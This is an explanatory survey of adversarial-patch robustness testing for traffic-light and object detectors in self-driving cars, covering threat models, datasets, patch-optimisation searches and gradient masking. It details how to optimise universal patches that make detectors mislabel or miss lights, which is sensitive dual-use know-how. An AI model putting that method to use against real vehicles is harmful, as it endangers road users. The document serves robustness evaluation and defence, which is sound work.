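# Robustness of Traffic-Light and Object Detectors to Adversarial Patches: How It Is Tested and What Gains Mean in Practice

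## Adversarial patches and how a camera finds traffic lights

An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted pattern that makes a computer-vision model miss objects, mislabel them or detect objects that aren't there. It covers a small, visible part of the image and rarely confuses a person looking at the same scene. Researchers make a patch by optimising its pattern against a neural network. The most practical kind is a universal patch, a single fixed pattern meant to fool a model on most images and at many positions. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) gave the classic demonstration in *Adversarial Patch*. An image classifier labelled their photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, the same classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

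This matters for automated driving because a car relies on such models to find pedestrians, signs and traffic lights. A traffic-light detector is robust to patches if it still finds the lights and identifies their colours when the most damaging patch the test rules allow is somewhere in view.

### What a classifier and a detector output

An image classifier takes a whole image and returns a probability for each class in its vocabulary, and the most probable class is its single answer for that image. Brown and colleagues believe that their attack exploits this restriction to one answer. A photograph may contain several objects, but the network is trained to name only one, so it learns to pick out the most salient. An optimised patch can be more salient than any real object.

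An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, width, height, class label and confidence score. Faster R-CNN builds this list in two stages. A first network slides a small window over the image's features and proposes nine candidate boxes at each position, in three sizes and three shapes. A second network then classifies the candidates that probably contain something. YOLO, short for "you only look once", builds the list in one pass. It divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts several boxes, a confidence for each, and class probabilities that apply if the box contains an object.

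Most of these candidate boxes cover empty road or sky, so the detector discards any that score below a confidence threshold. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) describes a YOLO traffic-light detector, trained at Bosch, that kept only boxes scoring above 0.3.

The remaining boxes usually include several around the same object, so the software removes duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats the process with the next-best remaining box. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

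IoU also determines whether a detection counts as correct, by comparing the predicted box with the true one drawn by a human annotator. The IoU must commonly be at least 0.5, but Metzen and colleagues required only 0.1. The threshold matters particularly for small objects, because an error of a few pixels lowers their IoU more. If a true box is 11 pixels wide and 23 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 3 pixels too far right and 5 too low, the IoU is 0.40, which is a miss at the 0.5 threshold but a hit at 0.1. If both boxes were ten times as wide and as high, the same error in pixels would give an IoU of 0.91.

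A patch can interfere at any of these points. It may push the confidence for a real light below the threshold, raise the confidence for an empty region above it, or change the label without changing the box.

### Why traffic lights are a hard case

The 11 by 23 pixels in that example are the average size of a light in the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset, a public collection of road images, according to *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025). A light of that size covers about 250 of the roughly 900,000 pixels in an image. Metzen and colleagues pasted a patch of 64 by 64 pixels into these images. It covered only 0.45% of the picture but had sixteen times the area of an average light.

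Unlike stop signs, traffic lights also change appearance. A poster fixed to a traffic-light pole stays in view through red, yellow and green, and its effect may differ between states. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that most earlier work on patches did not have to deal with a changing target. Because the lamps are also too high to reach easily, the researchers put their patches underneath, where posters often hang, instead of on the lights themselves. Arrow signals are harder still because their pictograms look so similar. A patch optimised to make the detector read red arrows as green also disrupted the labels of other green arrows.

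If a detector misclassifies a red light as green, the car can drive into crossing traffic. If it misclassifies a green light as red, the car can stop when the driver behind doesn't expect it to. A missed light is easier to catch than a misclassified one, provided the car has a map of traffic-light locations.

*Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues, 2023) sorts the networks used for this task into three groups: modified general-purpose detectors, multi-stage systems that combine networks with hand-written rules, and single-stage networks designed only for traffic lights. Modified general-purpose detectors are the most common, and most often they are based on YOLO, so experiments on ordinary YOLO models are relevant to traffic lights too.

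Self-driving systems combine the detector's output with other information. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) describes the system on the University of Toronto's self-driving car, which runs a YOLO detector on several cameras, merges the results, adds prior knowledge from a high-definition map, and then smooths the estimated colour over time with a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that the camera observes the true colour with errors. It combines each new observation with the colours that were likely a moment ago and the usual order in which lights change, so a single "green" in a long run of "red" barely changes the estimate. ATLAS, the framework on a research car in Karlsruhe, has a similar design, with two camera streams, a separate YOLO model for each, and a final step that works out which lights apply to the car's own lane and direction. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving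 software, first uses the map to mark the regions of the image where a light should appear, then runs a detector on only those regions and uses another network to classify the colour.

A wrong label in a single frame may therefore not affect the driving decision. But most published robustness figures come from testing the detector alone, one image at a time.

### From invisible noise to visible patches

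Research on adversarial examples began with changes to images that people could barely see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the small change that would most increase a network's error, and found that it could make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this vulnerability to the networks' largely linear behaviour, which lets thousands of tiny changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large one. This explanation gave them a fast way to generate adversarial examples, which they then used in training.

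Each of these perturbations was made for one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, then showed that a single pattern could fool a network on most images. The pattern altered each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Depending on the network, it changed the predicted label on 78% to 94% of unseen photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection. A pattern computed from only 500 images still fooled one network on more than 30% of new ones. A pattern computed for one of the six networks tested also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five.

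Attacking a car with such a perturbation is hard because somebody has to alter every pixel, which means tampering with the camera or its output. Brown and colleagues removed that requirement by using a visible patch. A perturbation with a per-pixel bound may touch the whole image but can change each pixel by at most a few percent of its range, whereas a patch covers only a small area but may take any colour there. Neither set of changes contains the other, so a model that withstands faint noise everywhere may still fail against a patch, and Brown and colleagues warned that defences built for small perturbations might not work against patches. They optimised their patch to make five ImageNet networks report a toaster, varying its position, size and rotation at random. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, worked much less well, so the effect does not come just from adding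 a toaster to the scene.

A toaster patch was expected to make a detector report a toaster without affecting the rest of the image. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried the original patch on Faster R-CNN, which still recognised everything else in the scene. They reasoned that the attack has to spoil the result in every region the detector considers, about 20,000 per image. Their own patch attacked the bounding boxes and the labels together, and they reported that it cut mean average precision (mAP, a summary score for detection quality) from 75% to below 3%.

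Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found a serious flaw in the DPatch result. Liu and colleagues did not limit their pixel values to the range of real colours, so no printer or screen could have reproduced the patches. With that limit in place, the DPatch method only lowered the mAP of a YOLO detector from 40.9% to 26.8%. Lee and Kolter optimised their own patch to maximise the detector's error on the true objects, and it lowered the mAP to 7.2% when placed at random positions in the image. This showed that Brown and colleagues were wrong about detectors, because a patch can stop a detector from finding objects that the patch does not touch. Lee and Kolter also printed their patch and held it up to a webcam, where it worked, though less well on objects farther from the patch.

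Other groups meanwhile put the pattern on the object itself, first on stop signs and then on people. Attacks on traffic-light detectors came later. Pavlitska and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier patch attack on these detectors, but Metzen and colleagues had used digital patches against them in 2021. The 2025 work was new in placing a printed patch beside a real light.

### The risk that a universal patch poses

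Metzen and colleagues sum up the danger from universal patches in one quantity, the universal adversarial risk:

$$\rho_{uni}(\theta) = \max_{\xi \in \mathcal{S}} A(\xi), \qquad \text{where} \quad A(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y,r}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta, \mathcal{F}(x,\xi,r), y)\big]$$

The model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed during the attack. The patch is $\xi$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed patches, such as all 64-by-64-pixel patterns in real colours. An image $x$ and its correct answer $y$ come from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of images the model must handle. The random draw $r$, from a distribution $\mathcal{R}$, determines where the patch lands, and the operation $\mathcal{F}$ pastes it there. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer; for a detector, it combines errors in the boxes, confidences and labels. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average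 over all images and placements, so $A(\xi)$ is the average loss that the patch $\xi$ causes. The risk is the largest average loss that any single patch in $\mathcal{S}$ can cause.

The risk depends on the order of the maximum and the average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined the risk for ordinary perturbations with the maximum inside the average, so the attacker can tailor a perturbation to each image. For a universal patch, the maximum is outside the average, so the attacker must choose one patch before seeing any image. Suppose there are two images and two possible patches, and each patch causes a loss of 1 on a different image and 0 on the other. An attacker who can choose a patch for each image gets an average loss of 1, while one who must use the same patch on both gets 0.5. For the same set of allowed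 patches, the universal risk can never be higher than the per-image risk.

Averaging over placements also makes a large difference, which Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) measured in *Suppress with a Patch*. They optimised a patch against a YOLO detector, always placing it in the centre of the image. Compared with a plain white square in the same spot, the patch removed 95% of the detections, but shifting it by as little as one pixel cut this to about 18%. A patch optimised at random positions removed 72%. A model can therefore look safe only because the patch was optimised for one position and tested at another.

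Nobody can try every possible patch, so researchers look for a strong one by gradient ascent. They start from random colours or a piece of a real image, paste the patch into a small batch of images at random positions, and compute the average loss. The same calculus that trains a network then gives the gradient, which tells them for each pixel of the patch whether a brighter or a darker value would raise that loss. They move every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, bring any value that has left the range of real colours back to its edge, and repeat with fresh images:

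$$\xi \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\xi + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{\xi}\,\hat{\rho})\big)$$

where $\hat{\rho}$ is the average loss on the current batch. Training a network lowers the loss by changing the weights; here the weights stay put and the patch changes to raise it. The climb can end at a patch that no small change improves although a quite different patch would do more harm, which is why Lee and Kolter ran theirs from five random starting points and kept the best. Whatever average loss the search reaches over the full set of images and placements, the true risk is at least that high.

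Adversarial training uses the search for attacks as a defence. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a min-max problem, in which an inner maximisation finds the attack that harms the current model most and an outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that harm. For universal patches, the aim is to find the $\theta$ with the smallest $\rho_{uni}(\theta)$. Maximisation and minimisation have to alternate because every change to the weights also changes which patch is worst. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead trained a network further on a fixed pool of ten universal perturbations, a newly computed one still fooled it on 76% of images, down from 94%. But recomputing a universal patch from scratch after every update would require a long search across many images and placements, which Metzen and colleagues consider intractable. Practical methods, including their own meta adversarial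 training, approximate the search by carrying patches over from one update to the next.

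## What the attacker is allowed to do in a test

Every robustness figure depends on the threat model, which is the set of rules that the researchers set for the attacker. These rules cover the attacker's goal, the size, position and number of the patches, what the attacker knows about the model, and whether one pattern has to work on every image. The universal adversarial risk represents the goal through its loss, the size rule through its set of allowed patches, and the position rule through its distribution of placements. Two tests of the same detector on the same images can give very different scores, both correct, if their rules differ.

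### Missed, invented and mislabelled objects

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, sorted attacks on detectors by goal. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss a real object, a mislabelling attack makes it detect the object but assign the wrong class, and a fabrication attack makes it report an object that isn't there. The same gradient search can serve all three goals with a different target for each. For vanishing, they searched for image changes that lowered the detector's training loss, calculated as if the image were empty. For mislabelling, they lowered the loss on a list of correct boxes with wrong labels. For fabrication, they raised the loss on the detector's own normal output, which made it report many confident false boxes.

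Their attacks changed every pixel by at most about 3% of its range instead of adding a patch, and computed a new change for each image. On one YOLO detector, vanishing cut the mAP from 83.4% to 0.3%, and fabrication cut it to 1.4%. Mislabelling cut it to 1.7% when the wrong label was the least likely class and to 4.6% when it was the runner-up. A reader couldn't tell from an mAP near zero alone which failure had occurred.

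Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, helps to separate missed objects from false detections, because a false box doesn't lower it. Without a defence, Metzen and colleagues' traffic-light detector lost about a fifth of its recall but more than three quarters of its mAP, which suggests that false lights were the larger problem. They also ran some of their searches with a loss that ignored false detections, to focus on hiding real lights.

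Pavlitska and colleagues tested only mislabelling because they consider the other two goals less realistic for traffic lights. A car with a stored map of traffic-light locations can detect that a light has vanished, and an invented light usually appears somewhere implausible. A mislabelled light doesn't conflict with the map, because the detector still finds a light where the map shows one and the map doesn't record the light's current colour.

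This argument depends on the quality of the map. Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) point out in *TLD-READY* that such maps restrict the car to annotated streets, and that annotations with mounting heights are particularly scarce. Errors in the map, the camera calibration and the car's estimated position also force the software to search a large region around each expected light. Their own system uses the arrows painted on the road, instead of a map, to work out which lights apply to the car. A car that relied on this system would have no stored light locations to compare with its detections, so it could not notice a missing light that way.

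Fabrication is also more plausible right beside a real light than in the middle of the road. Pavlitska and colleagues optimised their patches for mislabelling, but on two of their four datasets the detector missed real lights and reported false ones on the patch. If a detector misses a red light and reports a green one just below it, software that tolerates small position errors may conclude that the real light is green. Mislabelling is a sensible main attack goal to test when the car has a good map, but a test that counts only relabelled boxes would miss this combination.

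### Where the patch may go

Metzen and colleagues placed their patch almost anywhere in the image, shifting it at random from the centre by up to 512 pixels horizontally and 282 vertically, but they never let it overlap a real traffic light. Any light that the detector missed was therefore still fully visible.

Under this rule the attacker designs the pattern, but its position is random and the score is an average over positions. A real attacker putting up a poster would choose the spot. Lee and Kolter's printed patch worked less well on objects farther from it, so a well-placed patch could do more harm than the average in the test. In another respect the digital test is harsher than reality, because the attacker controls the exact pixel values and neither printing nor the camera degrades the pattern.

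Pavlitska and colleagues instead placed a patch directly under each light and made it two to three times as wide as the light's box. The patch moves and grows with the light, as a poster on the pole would. It is always next to the target, but the attacker can change few pixels when the light is far away. For an average light in the Bosch images, the patch is only 22 to 33 pixels wide. In images with several lights, the attack worked better on the larger ones, which the researchers attributed to this rescaling.

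Tests of person detectors usually put the patch on the person. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark with 94 patches and 94,000 images. The patch also hides part of the person, which may explain some of the lost detections whatever its pattern. Testing a plain patch of the same size shows how much hiding alone contributes. A patch placed on a traffic light could cover the lamps and hide their colour from human drivers as well. For these reasons, a score from a person-detection benchmark is weak evidence about the effect of a poster below a traffic light.

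Even with the placement rule fixed, the way the patch is added to the image can distort the result. Most digital tests paste it on as a flat picture. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested flat pasting and their own method, which reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and attaches the patch to a surface, against printed patches in seven real scenes. Success rates from their method agreed with the physical ones 99.3% of the time, against 93.5% for flat pasting. The difference was modest overall but severe in close views from the side, where flat pasting could predict a high success rate even though the printed patch almost never worked. *ALLUDE* (2026) describes a related problem in simulated scenes, where misplacing the patch by a couple of pixels can change its appearance drastically from frame to frame, unlike a real poster. The paper argues that this inconsistency leads evaluators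 to overestimate attacks and underestimate defences.

### How large a 64-pixel patch would be on the street

Researchers often give a patch's size as a share of the image. In their classification test, Metzen and colleagues put a patch of 24 by 24 pixels on images of 64 by 64 pixels, covering 14% of each image. Their traffic-light patch, at 64 by 64 pixels, covered 0.45% of an image of 1280 by 704 pixels. That is about one-thirtieth of the share in the classification test, although the patch was much larger than the traffic lights.

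A rough calculation shows how large it would be on the street. It is only illustrative, because Metzen and colleagues set the size in pixels and not in metres. An object's width in a camera image is proportional to its real width and inversely proportional to its distance. If a light of real width $W_{light}$ is $w$ pixels wide in the image, a patch that appears 64 pixels wide has a real width of

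$$W_{patch} = W_{light} \times \frac{64}{w} \times \frac{d_{patch}}{d_{light}}$$

where $d_{patch}$ and $d_{light}$ are the distances from the camera. For the light's real width, 30 cm is a reasonable value. Pavlitska and colleagues printed a 45 cm patch that was 1.5 times as wide as their mobile traffic light, which makes the light 30 cm wide. With an average light of 11 pixels and a patch at the same distance, the formula gives 0.30 × 64 / 11, or about 1.7 m.

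A typical light is smaller than the average one, because a few nearby lights pull the average up. Bosch reports a median width of about 8.6 pixels in its training images, which would make the patch 2.2 m wide. The widest light in the dataset measures 94 pixels, which would make the patch 20 cm wide. A patch size fixed in pixels can therefore correspond to very different physical sizes, depending on how large the light appears in the image.

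A 64-pixel patch can be physically smaller if it is closer to the camera. It needs to be about 87 cm wide at half the distance of an average light, and about 44 cm wide at a quarter of the distance. Pavlitska and colleagues consider anything larger than 80 cm infeasible for a realistic attack, so the patch would have to be less than half as far away as an average light.

But a nearer patch doesn't stay the same size for long. Suppose the light is 60 m away and the patch 15 m away. After the car drives 7.5 m, the patch doubles from 64 to 128 pixels, while the light grows only from 11 to about 13. After another 7.5 m, the car has reached the patch and the light is still 45 m away. A patch on the traffic-light pole stays in view much longer and keeps the same size relative to the light, but both grow in the image as the car approaches, so a fixed size of 64 pixels in every image matches neither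 case.

A poster two to three times as wide as a distant light has only an eighth to a quarter of the area of a 64-pixel patch. A detector that passes Metzen and colleagues' test has therefore withstood a larger pattern than such a poster, but the test does not always place the pattern right beside the light.

### One patch or several

A second patch makes the attack stronger, but in the one comparison that Zheng and colleagues report, the first patch caused most of the loss in accuracy. They used patches from an attack method called T-SEA and measured average precision for people, which is the area under the precision-recall curve. With one, two and three patches, an undefended YOLO detector scored 32.2%, 29.8% and 27.1%, and Faster R-CNN scored 43.7%, 41.0% and 36.5%. With one patch and the best defence, the YOLO detector scored 87.4%, so the first patch had lowered the undefended detector's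 score by at least 55 points, and the next two lowered it by only about 5 more in total. The number of patches matters more for certified defences, because their mathematical guarantees hold only for the number and size of patches stated in advance.

In traffic-light tests, the placement rule determines the number of patches. Metzen and colleagues used one patch per image. Pavlitska and colleagues assumed one under every light, which means an average of about two posters per image in the Bosch dataset and seven in the largest dataset they used. Putting a poster under every light at a big junction would be difficult for an attacker, but it may be necessary, because patching only one of several relevant lights did not work in their later trials with a complete driving system.

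### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's architecture, weights and gradients. Pavlitska and colleagues also include access to its data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't look inside the model, but can try patches and watch the output, or optimise a patch on another model and hope it transfers.

An attacker who knows less about the model usually mounts a weaker attack, which gives the defender a better score. In Metzen and colleagues' classification test, a model with ordinary adversarial training kept 23% accuracy against a random search that used no gradients, but only 6% against the strongest of their white-box attacks. Testing with the random search alone would therefore have given a figure almost four times the model's lowest measured accuracy.

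Researchers usually measure robustness with white-box tests because a white-box attacker can do anything that an attacker with less information can. Assuming full knowledge is also realistic for some traffic-light detectors. Polley and colleagues published the weights of theirs, and Pavlitska and colleagues attacked models from the same work. For a commercial car with secret weights, a white-box result is better read as a warning about what could happen if the weights leaked or if an attack developed on a similar model also worked on the car's. If the car also has a defence against patches, full knowledge includes that defence, and an attack optimised against the detector and the defence together is called adaptive.

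Papers don't always use the labels "black-box" and "white-box" consistently. Chow and colleagues call their universal perturbation a black-box attack because applying it to a new image needs no access to the model and takes about a thousandth of a second. But they first spent eight hours computing it on the same detector they attacked, so it was white-box by the usual definition.

### One pattern for how many images

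Chow and colleagues' results also show that an attack is weaker when it uses one pattern for every image. With the same limit on pixel changes and the same goal of making objects vanish, perturbations made for individual images reduced the YOLO detector's mAP to 0.3%, while the universal one reduced it to 14.2%. For SSD512, another single-pass detector, mAP fell from 79.8% to 9.9% and 46.2%, respectively. These perturbations cover the whole image, so the gap for patches may differ, but scores from universal and per-image tests should never be compared as if they measured the same thing.

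Universal patches also differ in how wide a range of scenes they are meant to work in. In their digital tests, Pavlitska and colleagues optimised each patch on a dataset's training images and tested it on separate images from the same dataset. For their trials with printed patches, they used pictures of the specific lights they meant to attack. A patch for one junction has to work in far less varied scenes than a patch for a whole country, and a real attacker may need only one junction.

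### The four traffic-light datasets

Pavlitska and colleagues ran their digital tests on four datasets that Polley and colleagues had used a year earlier to compare detectors without any attack. The table combines figures from both papers. BSTLD is the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, LISA is another public dataset, HDTLR is a private one recorded in Karlsruhe, and DTLD is the DriveU Traffic Light Dataset.

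| Dataset | Classes | Training / test images | Image size (pixels) | Mean light size (pixels) | Lights per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSTLD | 4 | 5,093 / 8,334 | 1280 × 720 | 11 × 23 | 1.85 |
| LISA | 7 | 12,775 / 3,348 | 1280 × 960 | 35 × 56 | 2.96 |
| HDTLR | 16 | 4,188 / 1,098 | 1280 × 960 | 20 × 55 | 2.15 |
| DTLD | 20 | 28,525 / 12,453 | 2048 × 1024 | 16 × 51 | 7.02 |

The number of classes depends partly on the researchers' choices. Ulm University's *DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD)* contains more than 230,000 annotated lights from 11 German cities. Its labels for colour, arrow, orientation and relevance combine into 344 classes. Polley and colleagues kept only the colours and arrows meant for cars, plus a class for lights that are off, which left 20 classes. Bosch labelled its training images with 15 classes but its test images with only red, yellow, green and off.

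Detectors score lower on small lights even without an attack. The same YOLO model reached an mAP of 0.99 on HDTLR but only 0.61 on BSTLD and 0.58 on DTLD. Polley and colleagues attribute the HDTLR result to its small, easy test set, in which the lights are close to the car and therefore large. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the model scored only 0.62 on LISA, where the lights are even larger on average. A drop in mAP is hard to interpret without the clean score, since a patch that halved each score would take 0.50 off the HDTLR figure but only 0.29 off the DTLD one.

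Whether small lights favour the attacker or the detector depends on how the patch is sized. A patch of fixed pixel size becomes larger relative to the light as lights get smaller, which favours the attacker, while a patch scaled to the light shrinks with it and loses detail, which favours the detector. Researchers can also avoid the problem by leaving small lights out. Polley and colleagues report that Bach and colleagues dropped distant lights and rarer arrows from DTLD, which cut its test set from 12,453 images to 6,653. A robustness score on the remaining images would not cover the distant lights that a car has to detect first.

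The attacker's job is easier when a dataset has few classes. In BSTLD, an attack from red to green has a single target label, whereas in DTLD the attacker may need a green arrow that points in the right direction. Pavlitska and colleagues found BSTLD the easiest dataset to attack and suggest that its small number of classes could explain this. But BSTLD also has the smallest lights, and their comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

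When a dataset has few classes, a rare class also gets a lot of weight, because mAP is a plain average over classes. On BSTLD, one of Polley and colleagues' detectors averaged 0.83 over red, yellow and green, but only 0.62 when unlit lights were included as a fourth class. Four times 0.62 is almost exactly three times 0.83, so the detector must have scored about zero on unlit lights. No patch can lower a score of zero, so a quarter of the robustness score would be fixed before the attack started.

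The BSTLD test set is also less varied than its 8,334 images suggest. They are consecutive frames at about 15 per second, so they cover roughly nine minutes of driving. The training images cover nearly three hours, because Bosch annotated them about two seconds apart. Neighbouring test frames show almost the same scene, so a patch that works at one junction can count as a success hundreds of times.

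## How a test searches for the strongest patch

A robustness score depends on the attack as much as on the model, so a high score can mean either that the model is robust or that the search for a patch was poor. If a search finds a patch that leaves a classifier 40% accurate, that figure is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because the search may have missed another allowed patch that would leave it 10% accurate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender who claims robustness has to show that no attack can succeed, so one successful attack refutes the claim.

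### A single search

Metzen and colleagues use the gradient ascent described earlier, in a version they call stochastic projected gradient descent (S-PGD), although it raises the loss. Each round uses a fresh batch of images, 64 for the classifier or 4 for the traffic-light detector, and moves every colour value in the patch one step along the sign of its gradient. The search runs for 2,500 rounds for the classifier and 4,000 for the detector. With a step size α of 0.01, a red value of 0.50 moves to 0.51 if its gradient is positive, whether that gradient is 2 or 0.00002. A value of 0.995 would move to 1.005, outside the valid range, so the search sets it to 1.

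Fresh batches keep the patch from being tuned to the peculiarities of a few images and positions, which would make it work poorly elsewhere. A whole search uses about 160,000 combinations of image and position in the classifier test and 16,000 in the detector test. Four images give only a rough estimate of the average loss, so many steps in the detector search will be partly wrong. Momentum reduces this error by mixing earlier gradients into the current one. A momentum of 0.9 averages over roughly the last ten steps, and 0.99 over roughly the last hundred.

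An attack can fail if its steps use the gradient's full value instead of only its sign. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence whose developers tested it this way. Their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss, but more than 32% of the time with a loss whose gradients vary less in size. When a classifier is confident, the gradient of the usual loss can be as small as 0.00001, and a step proportional to it barely changes the image. Tramèr and colleagues later reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% on one dataset and below 1% on another.

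The step size also shrinks during the search, to 1% of its starting value, so the patch changes a lot early on and only in detail at the end. If the starting value is too small, the search barely changes the patch, and the model can appear robust even if it isn't. For example, if α begins at 0.0001, the smallest value that Metzen and colleagues tried, the 2,500 steps together can move a colour value by only about 5% of its range (without momentum). A search from random colours would end with a patch that still looked almost random.

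### Making the search stronger

A single run of S-PGD can end at a weak patch, so Metzen and colleagues ran it many times with different settings. They also added three variants that search the set of patches in other ways. The table lists the settings they combined.

| Setting | Classifier | Traffic-light detector |
|---|---|---|
| Starting patch | random colours, or a real image | random colours, or a crop of a road image |
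| Step size α | seven values from 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 |
| Momentum | 0, 0.9, 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Low-pass filter (cutoff frequency) | off, 12 | off, 25, 50, 100, 250 |
| Loss | standard | standard, and two variants |

If every combination ran, there were 84 searches for each classifier and 120 for each detector. The classifiers were also attacked with patches reused from earlier in training.

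A search that starts from a piece of a photograph begins in a different region of the set of possible patches than one that starts from random colours. The photograph already contains edges, shapes or textures that the model has learned to recognise, and the search can exaggerate them. Random colours average out to grey noise, which lacks these features. Starting from a photograph has a larger effect if the tester tries many pieces and uses the one that raises the loss most.

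The low-pass filter removes fine detail from the patch before it is pasted into the image. It converts the patch into a sum of waves, from broad changes in colour to pixel-sized detail, deletes all waves above a cutoff frequency, and converts the result back into a picture. The search still adjusts the underlying patch, but only the smooth part reaches the model. The filter can help S-PGD find stronger patches, even though in principle it weakens the attack by limiting the search to a subset of the patches already available. Metzen and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better-behaved optimisation problem. Neighbouring pixels have to change together, so the search is less likely to get stuck in fine noise. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark uses a milder preference for smooth patches, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels in the objective for making them.

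Reusing old patches guards against a problem specific to trained defences, which is that training may hide a weakness from new searches without removing it. Metzen and colleagues ran an attack after every training epoch (one pass through the training images), starting from whichever earlier patch did the most harm to the current model. Every five epochs they added a search from random colours to bring in new patterns. They did not use patches produced by their own training method, because that might have biased the comparison.

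The choice of loss also matters for detectors. A patch can raise the standard loss a lot by producing false lights without hiding any real ones, so one variant of the loss leaves out false detections. The other variant drops the errors in objectness (the confidence that a box contains anything) and keeps the rest.

The reported score is the detector's lowest under any of these attacks. Metzen and colleagues took the minimum separately for recall and mAP, so a detector's two scores can come from different patches.

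### What a weak test hides

The clearest example is a classifier trained with universal adversarial training, which updates a single patch alongside the model's weights. It was 49% accurate on clean images and 41% accurate against patches that started from random colours. A tester who tried only those patches would have reported a loss of 8 points. Accuracy was 12% with reused patches, 15% with the low-pass filter, and 9% with patches that started from real images.

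The random-start search could have found the patches that broke this classifier, since it had the same patch size, the same range of colours and full access to the gradients, but it missed them. The training method had also started its patch from random colours, and Metzen and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted to attacks of this kind. They saw a milder form of the same effect in a version of their meta adversarial training that started its patches from random colours. That version kept 56% accuracy against random starts but only 26% against the low-pass attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns against testing only with the attack used in training, even if that attack is the strongest one known.

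No single addition to the suite would have found the strongest patch for every model. Starting the search from real images worked best against universal adversarial training, while the filter worked best against the randomly initialised version of meta adversarial training. A third model, trained with only one search step per batch, scored 53% to 55% against new searches but 46% against reused patches.

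Even repeated training runs of the same method can have different weaknesses. Metzen and colleagues also tested universal noise that covers the whole image and changes each pixel by at most 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. Averaged over five runs, ordinary adversarial training kept at least 26% accuracy against each type of attack. But the average of each run's lowest score was only 21%, which can happen only if different attacks were strongest on different runs. The classifier from universal adversarial training scored 23% against all three kinds of new search and 17% against reused noise, so its weakness to other starting points was much less visible with noise than with patches.

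The traffic-light detectors showed a similar pattern. The detector trained with universal adversarial training had an mAP of 0.41 on clean images and 0.40 against random-start patches, so those patches seemed to have almost no effect. Starting the patch from a crop of a road image lowered its mAP to 0.29, and adding the low-pass filter lowered it to 0.26. The mAP of a related detector, also trained against a single patch with one search step at a time, fell from 0.40 to 0.17.

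The filter did not make patches more effective against every detector or on every measure. Random-start patches hurt the undefended detector most, cutting its mAP to 0.09, compared with 0.16 for filtered patches. Filtered patches were also poor at hiding real lights from any detector. They were better at producing false ones, perhaps because a traffic light in these images is little more than a few smooth spots of colour.

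Finding a strong patch also depended partly on luck with the settings. Only a few random-start configurations did serious damage to the classifiers trained with ordinary adversarial training. Most searches that started from a crop of a road image failed to lower the mAP of the defended detectors, although the best ones succeeded. A tester who ran one search with default settings would probably have missed these weaknesses and overrated the defences.

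Averaging a detector's results over several attacks can be as misleading as testing with a single weak attack, because an attacker will use the one that works best. Zheng and colleagues report both the mean and the minimum score across attacks for each defence. With SAC, a defence that finds and masks patches, a YOLOv3 detector's average precision for people had a mean of 73% across the attacks but was 49% against the strongest.

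### Gradient masking

A gradient search can also fail because the gradient doesn't show how to improve the patch. For example, a defence might round every colour to one of eight levels before the image enters the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. S-PGD then has no direction to follow, although a larger change might fool the network easily. Researchers call this gradient masking. The harmful patches still exist, but the defence makes them harder to find with this method.

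Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, and describe three causes. Some defences contain steps with no usable derivative, like the rounding above. Others make random choices each time they process an image, so a gradient computed for one choice is wrong for the next. Others use a very long chain of computations, which shrinks the gradient to almost nothing or makes it too large to use.

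Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One defence resized and padded every image at random. It kept 32.8% accuracy in its developers' strongest test, which used a small set of fixed random choices because they considered a larger set computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the full range of random choices, and accuracy dropped to zero. (S-PGD handles random patch positions in the same way.) Another defence, PixelDefend, cleaned images with a generative model, and its developers claimed 46% accuracy. The attackers ran the cleaning step as usual but ignored it when they computed the gradient, and accuracy fell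 to 9%.

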